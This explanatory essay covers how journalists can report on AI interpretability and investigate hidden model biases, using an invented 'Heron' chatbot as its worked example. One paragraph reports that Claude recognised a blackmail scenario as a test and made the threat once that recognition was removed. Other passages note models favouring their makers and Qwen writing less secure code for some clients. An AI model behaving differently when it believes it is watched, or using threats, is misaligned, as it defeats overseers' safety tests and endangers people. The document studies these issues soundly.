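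Other reporters got it right on the first day. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) stated near the top that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything". It also noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, which showed readers how the company had chosen to present its findings. 刘 (2026), in *AI开始有意识了吗*, asked in the headline whether AI was becoming conscious, but in the text called this the point most open to misreading and explained that a similar structure does not imply feelings. 刘 also described an experiment that is much more informative about the lens than the headline is. When the researchers removed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero.

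A month later, Bergmann (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article for IBM, that both admirers and critics had frequently taken Anthropic to be claiming consciousness. Bergmann corrected them, explaining that the paper describes some patterns as analogous to one prominent model of conscious thought. But the article's introduction says the research shows when we can trust language models, which is also more than a lens can show.

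The argument about consciousness also drew attention away from a more practically important result. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026) that the lens showed Claude had identified a well-known blackmail scenario as a test before it replied. When the researchers removed the pattern for "this is a test", Claude made the threat. 虎嗅网 argues that safety tests may therefore measure how well a model takes tests. The concern is reasonable, but removing a pattern can have other effects, so the experiment needs a comparison with other removed patterns before anyone draws that conclusion.

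NLAs are prone to similar exaggeration. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, Glitchwire, a minor site, ran the headline *Anthropic Just Read Claude's Hidden Thoughts For The First Time* (2026) under the byline "AI Desk". An NLA produces a new description, whereas "read" implies that the text was already there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that an NLA's training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. A more accurate headline would have been "Anthropic trains AI to describe Claude's internal states, with frequent errors".

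In these examples, the exaggerations were mostly in headlines and introductions, while the caveats came further down, where fewer people would see them. The examples can't show what share of the coverage was wrong.

### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

Designers of these tools also have to decide where to put caveats. PatchLens explains what a reading can and can't show alongside the reading, on the grounds that people won't connect a warning on another page with the result in front of them. It also includes several other measures meant to help beginners.

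| Design choice | Evidence for it | What nobody has shown in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Guided examples | Pilot users could not find their way around without guidance, and trial participants reused the tutorial's experiments | That guided users draw fewer false conclusions |
| Words instead of coloured grids of numbers | Ten of the 13 workshop students knew little or nothing about heatmaps, and ELIA's users found its heatmap the hardest part to use | That people interpret the words more accurately |
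| Caveats beside the result | Research on other tools shows that people read too much into explanations | That a caveat changes what anyone concludes |
| Intervention as well as observation | Workshop students asked for it, and it tests what a lens can only suggest | That beginners interpret a patch correctly |
| AI-written explanations | ELIA's users scored highly with them | That they would have scored lower without them |

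The evidence is strongest for giving people guidance. Lincroft and colleagues also cite a 1998 review of learning with computer simulations, which found that people who explore without guidance do worse than those who have it. Interactivity alone is not enough. Zhao and colleagues found in a comparison that interactive pages improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data, but scores on language models fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial.

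Caveats may help less than expected. PatchLens users tended to rate their understanding above their accuracy even with the explanations next to the grid. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that this version only partly meets its aim of stating the limits where people read the result. They changed many features at once, so their trial can't isolate the effect of any one. They offer their advice as considerations for designers, not guidelines.

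Popularity is also a poor guide. ELIA's users gave their highest ratings for clarity to a three-dimensional plot in which prompts for similar tasks form clusters. The software draws the plot by reducing thousands of numbers per prompt to three. Omitting most of the information can make a plot easy to read, but two prompts that look close together may differ a lot in what was left out.

None of these studies tested working journalists. Reporters might do better than the participants because they are used to doubting a source and looking for a second one, or worse because they work to deadlines and a striking word makes a better story than an ambiguous grid. News coverage can't settle this because it shows how reporters describe a company's findings, not how they interpret a tool themselves.

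A fairly inexpensive experiment could show whether a caveat keeps reporters from basing false stories on lens readings. Researchers could give reporters twenty readings, ten from models with a known bias and ten from models without it, and ask which ones they would pursue and what they would write. Half of the reporters would see a caveat beside each reading, and the researchers would compare the number of false stories in the two groups.

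## What would a reporter need before publishing a finding?

Suppose a newspaper gets a tip about Heron, an open-weight chat model from the company Lakeside. The source, who used to grade answers for Lakeside, says the company trained Heron to favour Tarn, a running-shoe maker that has invested in Lakeside. The model, the companies and all the results for Heron in this section are invented so that one example can cover every step of an investigation. The other studies and cases are real.

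### Turning the tip into a claim

The source claims that Heron favours Tarn and that Lakeside trained it to do so. Tests on the model can settle the first claim but not the second.

The reporter also needs to define "favours". Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a running-shoe brand, and the most common answer was Nike. When Parikh asked them to recommend one, it was Brooks. The most common answer changed for 26 of 42 kinds of product when the models had to recommend brands and then pick one. Recommending a less famous brand is therefore normal for a chatbot, so only a comparison with other models can show whether Heron is unusual.

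The reporter settles on this claim: "When a user asks for a running shoe without naming a brand, Heron puts Tarn first more often than similar open-weight models do." Before running anything, the reporter writes it down, along with the model version, the prompts, the scoring rule and the result that would end the investigation. Researchers call this preregistration.

The case of COMPAS, a program US courts used to score how likely defendants were to reoffend, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score meant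 about the same for both groups. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures were correct. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a test flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who didn't reoffend, or 40%. In the second it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who didn't reoffend, or 10%.

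ProPublica published its data and code, so others could examine the dispute. It used scores and public records and had no access to COMPAS's formula. For Heron, the lesson is to choose the main measure in advance and tell readers if another reasonable measure gives a different answer.

### Testing the behaviour first

The reporter asks Heron and three similar models 400 questions from runners. Heron recommends Tarn first in 124 replies (31%), while the other models average 9%. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 17 and 27 percentage points. A paired-input test, in which only the brand name in a shoe's description changes, also suggests that Heron favors Tarn.

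A second test could use the design of Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, who preregistered a study of how models discuss bad news about the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories and had other models rate how favourable the replies were. The basic comparison, applied to Heron, is:

partiality = (Heron on Tarn − Heron on rivals) − (other models on Tarn − other models on rivals)

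If Heron's replies average 3.9 out of 5 on bad news about Tarn and 3.1 on bad news about its rivals, the first difference is 0.8. If the other models average 3.5 and 3.2, the second difference is 0.3, perhaps because Tarn's scandals are milder. Heron's partiality is the first difference minus the second, or 0.5. Finke and Casper used a fuller statistical model that also accounted for differences between stories, question wordings and judges.

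They found partiality in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, most strongly in xAI's, and no clear evidence of it in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. But they say they cannot tell the reason from their experiments. A company might have intended the effect, or caused it by accident, for example by training on text written by its own staff. They also consider that a model might have independently developed the goal of protecting its maker.

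The preference could also depend on who the model is told it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the company linked to their assigned identity, even when that identity was false. The reporter can test this by telling Heron in a system prompt that a different company made it. If the preference for Tarn disappears, it probably comes from Heron's association with Lakeside, and not from anything specific to shoes.

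Results can also change with the task. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance of an AI breakthrough after reading a post that tagged their own company, another company or none. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI on this task, although Finke and Casper found partiality overall in it and two other OpenAI models. A headline about Heron should therefore mention shoe recommendations, the task the reporter tested.

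### Sixteen false finds

The newspaper could publish the behavioural result now, but the editor wants to know what causes it. A university partner has a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features for one of Heron's layers, and looks for features that are more active just before Heron recommends Tarn than just before it recommends another brand. A feature passes if an association that strong would arise by chance no more than once in a thousand times.

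That sounds strict, but the search includes 16,000 features:

expected false finds = 16,000 × 1/1,000 = 16

Suppose the search returns 19 features. Most are probably coincidences, but one may well have a label that looks damning, such as "paid sponsorship". Searching 32 layers of the same size would produce about 512 false finds. Even for a single layer of GPT-2 small, one dictionary on Neuronpedia has 24,576 features, enough to produce about 25 false finds. One feature in that dictionary promotes words such as "journalism" and "investigative" and is active on only 0.028% of tokens, or about one in 3,600. In 200 short prompts, such a feature might appear once, and that single prompt would determine what it seemed to be associated with.

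The usual protection is to split the prompts before the search. The partner uses 200 of the 400 prompts to find candidates, and the reporter withholds the other 200 until the partner has written down the list. If all 19 candidates were coincidences, the expected number passing the same test on the withheld prompts would be 19 × 1/1,000, or about 0.02. Similar questions should go into the same half, since a reworded copy of a search prompt is not a new test. If nothing passes, the partner can search again but will need new prompts to confirm the new candidates.

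A reporter could instead use a stricter threshold. Dividing the usual 5% by 16,000 gives about three in a million, which limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. But a threshold this strict also misses weaker real associations, so splitting the data is often more useful in a small investigation.

The same danger exists without any internal tools. In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, reported that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for some clients than for others. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on the site anoni.net, attacks succeeded against 70% of the applications it wrote for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Hirundo had chosen the programming task because it had the most marked gap of 11 in a small sample. If none of 11 independent tasks had a real gap, the chance that at least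 one would still pass a 5% test is:

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

Hirundo's tests suggested that the gaps were unlikely to be random. This evidence is stronger if the company ran the task again after choosing it than if it reused the runs that led to the choice. Hirundo said it could not tell whether anyone had created the gap deliberately.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It recommends running the same analysis on an untrained network with random weights. If the analysis still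 seems to find the concept there, the original result is little evidence of what the model learned in training.

They tried this with three kinds of probe and 100 randomised networks for each:

| What the probe predicted | Model | Result against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks |
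| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were clearly better |
| The location of a place from its name | Pythia 160M | The last layers were clearly better, but much of the information was already in the words' starting lists of numbers |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Random networks also carry information about the input words, as the tests of sparse autoencoders suggested, and words such as "awful" indicate sentiment. The control measures how much the trained layers add to that information.

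For Heron, the partner could train a probe to predict which questions lead to a Tarn recommendation, then repeat this on randomised copies of Heron. The formula for the p-value, a measure of how surprising the result would be if training had made no difference, is:

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the real model, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. If many copies match the real model, the probe may have learned only that Heron recommends Tarn when a question mentions trails.

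The random copies can't write sensible recommendations, so they are a control only for readings of the activations, not for behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that such controls need not take much computation. A test with shuffled labels, for instance, can reuse saved activations. They also exempt exploratory work from these controls, so the partner can search freely as long as the confirmation is strict.

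### From a candidate to a cause

Two of the 19 features pass on the reserved prompts. One makes the word "Tarn" more likely, so it only restates the output. The other is active on enthusiastic product reviews. When the partner removes it while Heron answers the reserved questions, first-place recommendations for Tarn fall from 62 of 200 to 28. Removing any one of twenty other equally active features leaves the number between 57 and 66. Heron still recommends shoes as often as before and still answers factual questions about Tarn, so the removal hasn't just damaged the model or deleted the name.

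The newspaper can now describe this feature as *a* cause of the recommendations, but not as *the* cause, because the recommendations may have several. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two components copy the same input and either one is enough to produce the output. An explanation that includes only one of the components, whichever it is, fits the behaviour perfectly.

The partner then repeats the whole analysis on a comparison model that doesn't favour Tarn. If removing a "product review" feature from that model also halves its few Tarn recommendations, the feature is probably part of how models recommend products in general, so Heron's unusual preference still needs an explanation.

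Lakeside has also published Heron's base version, which completes the sentence "If you want a good running shoe, I recommend" with Tarn 8% of the time. The chat version does so 27% of the time when given the same plain text. This suggests that Lakeside's later training strengthened the preference, but a reporter would need more evidence before writing that Lakeside trained Heron to favour Tarn.

Parikh's results are a strong reason not to. Three open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training also shifted towards particular brands in later training, by 11 to 24 percentage points. The shift came during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Yet a search of about 260,000 such pairs for one model found only three in which the preferred answer to a request for advice on the relevant products named the brand. The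 model could therefore start recommending a brand without anyone including examples that praised it. Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the AI models used to judge which answers are better.

### Asking the developer

Before publication, the reporter sends Lakeside the exact claim, the prompts, the settings, the results and a description of the internal tests. Specific questions are the most useful, such as whether Tarn supplied or paid for any training data, which people or models judged the answers, and whether Lakeside tested for brand preferences before the release.

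The reply may include an explanation that the reporter can check. If Lakeside says that another company's model judged the answers, the reporter can ask that model about running shoes too. Parikh did something similar with Tulu 3, an open model trained on answers that GPT-4o had rated. Where the two models had preferred different brands, the training moved Tulu's choices about 8 points towards GPT-4o's. If Heron's judge also favours Tarn, Lakeside may have passed on the preference without knowing it.

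A reporter should tell readers if the company doesn't reply. The English version of the anoni.net article *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) states near the top that no response from the Qwen team and no independent replication had been found. It also discloses that the two companies behind the measurements publish modified versions of the models, so they have an interest in finding faults in the originals.

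The newspaper should also publish its prompts and code, along with the model's replies. It should keep a copy of the feature dictionary, because the website that hosts it may close.

### Which words the evidence supports

The stronger the verb a reporter uses to describe a finding, the more evidence the reporter needs. Frank's hierarchy of evidence covers representation and effects inside the model, but a news story may also make claims about behaviour, training and intent.

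| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Heron recommends Tarn more often than similar models" | A behavioural test with prompts and a measure chosen in advance, and a gap too large for chance |
| "Heron encodes a link between these questions and Tarn" | A probe or feature that works on reserved prompts and does better than shuffled labels and randomised networks |
| "This feature contributes to the recommendations" | A change in the answers when the feature is removed, little change when others are, and no general damage |
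| "The preference grew during later training" | The same test on the base and chat versions in the same format, or on checkpoints from each stage |
| "This training material caused the preference" | The material itself, and an experiment that trains a model with and without it |
| "Lakeside trained Heron to favour Tarn" | A document, an admission or well-supported testimony about what Lakeside intended, as well as evidence of the behaviour |

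A newspaper can accurately say that a model "encodes" information, but it should explain that the model may not use that information, because most readers will assume it does.

A study described in Fortune (2026) shows how much work it takes to test a claim about training material. The researchers looked for Chinese state-coordinated media in an open training dataset, found that commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from that media, and then further trained a version of Llama 2 to see how such material affects a model. Even these tests don't show what any company intended.

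News reports often use the strongest wording. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* opens by saying Qwen is "programmed for censorship". Deliberate training is the most likely explanation for Qwen's behaviour, but "programmed" presents it as fact. "Regularly withholds information about Tiananmen Square" would be as serious an accusation and much easier to defend.

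### Has a newsroom done this?

No news organisation appears to have published an investigation that relied on a language model's activations. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots by their answers and found that none would give information about the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* compared how chatbots responded to five situations that Chinese workers commonly face.

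The closest precedent is a 2023 investigation of a simpler kind of model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED examined a system that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports calls it one of the first investigations to take such a system apart "from the inside out". The team had the model file, the code and the training data, and could test the model on anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). The published story, reproduced by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

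Getting access took most of the effort. The team made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) adds that the work took nearly two years, and that Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file. The reporters got the training data because officials had accidentally left it in the source code of some charts. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the file in an afternoon, but the training data is often still missing. A language model is also much harder to analyze than a risk-scoring model.

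### Who could do the work

A newsroom with one data journalist could do the behavioural tests on Heron. The internal tests need a specialist because, as Lincroft and colleagues observe, existing research tools are designed for users who already understand the computation. Newsrooms also have little guidance. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026) reviews research on how news organisations evaluate the AI tools they use, and finds that the topic has received little attention.

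The Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network* funds, mentors and trains journalists for ten-month reporting projects on AI in general, and shares their methods with other newsrooms and civil society groups. Its first four groups included 35 fellows reporting in 29 countries. Ten months would be enough for the Heron investigation, and a fellowship could help a reporter find a partner.

Academic audit groups are well suited to help with the behavioural part. According to *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa, who runs one at the University of Pennsylvania and has co-written an open-access book on the subject, defines an AI audit as a way to learn how a system works "without direct access to the internals". A reporter who wants features removed from a model would therefore need an interpretability group instead. One candidate is the Bau Lab, a university group whose *Auditing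 AI Bias* uses DeepSeek's open weights to explain to general readers what the model does internally when it avoids discussing Tiananmen Square. Journalism researchers can also help, as in *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (2025), which audited a text classifier trained on the *New York Times* archive.

Civil society groups often know the subject and the language best. They can write realistic questions and recognise misleading answers, which a probe or a computer scientist may not be able to do. But a campaigning group may want a particular result, and a laboratory may hope for a striking discovery. So someone who didn't take part in the search should score the reserved prompts, preferably without knowing which replies came from Heron.

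### Is internal work worth the time?

Reporters have good reason to leave the internals alone. Readers see a model's recommendations, not its activations, and a reporter can document the recommendations in days. Finke and Casper found evidence of partiality at four companies without examining any model's internals. Prompting can also reveal facts that a model withholds, as Casademunt and colleagues showed with censored Chinese models. A newsroom that spends a month on one feature of Heron could have tested dozens of products for bias instead.

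Inspecting a model's internals can also be wasted effort if the question is about intent. Even a perfect understanding of Heron's computation would not show whether Tarn paid for the preference, but an interview with a second former employee might.

The opposing argument is that behavioural tests leave too many explanations open. Lakeside could say that Heron prefers Tarn because runners ask for light shoes, or because its training data included many reviews. A reporter can test some of these explanations by changing the prompts, which is cheap to automate, as Karvonen and colleagues found. But if the preference persists through every change of wording, intervening in the activations may be the only way for an outsider to learn what it depends on. Intervening could also suggest further cases to test. If the product-review feature affects shoe recommendations, it might also affect recommendations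 of hotels or banks in which Lakeside's investors have a stake.

Most newsrooms should first establish how the model behaves, with evidence strong enough to publish without internal tests. Internal tests are worth a partner's time when the cause of the behaviour would change the story, for example when the developer has offered an innocent explanation that an intervention could refute. In the Heron case, the former grader's documents would probably be more useful than either behavioural or internal tests.
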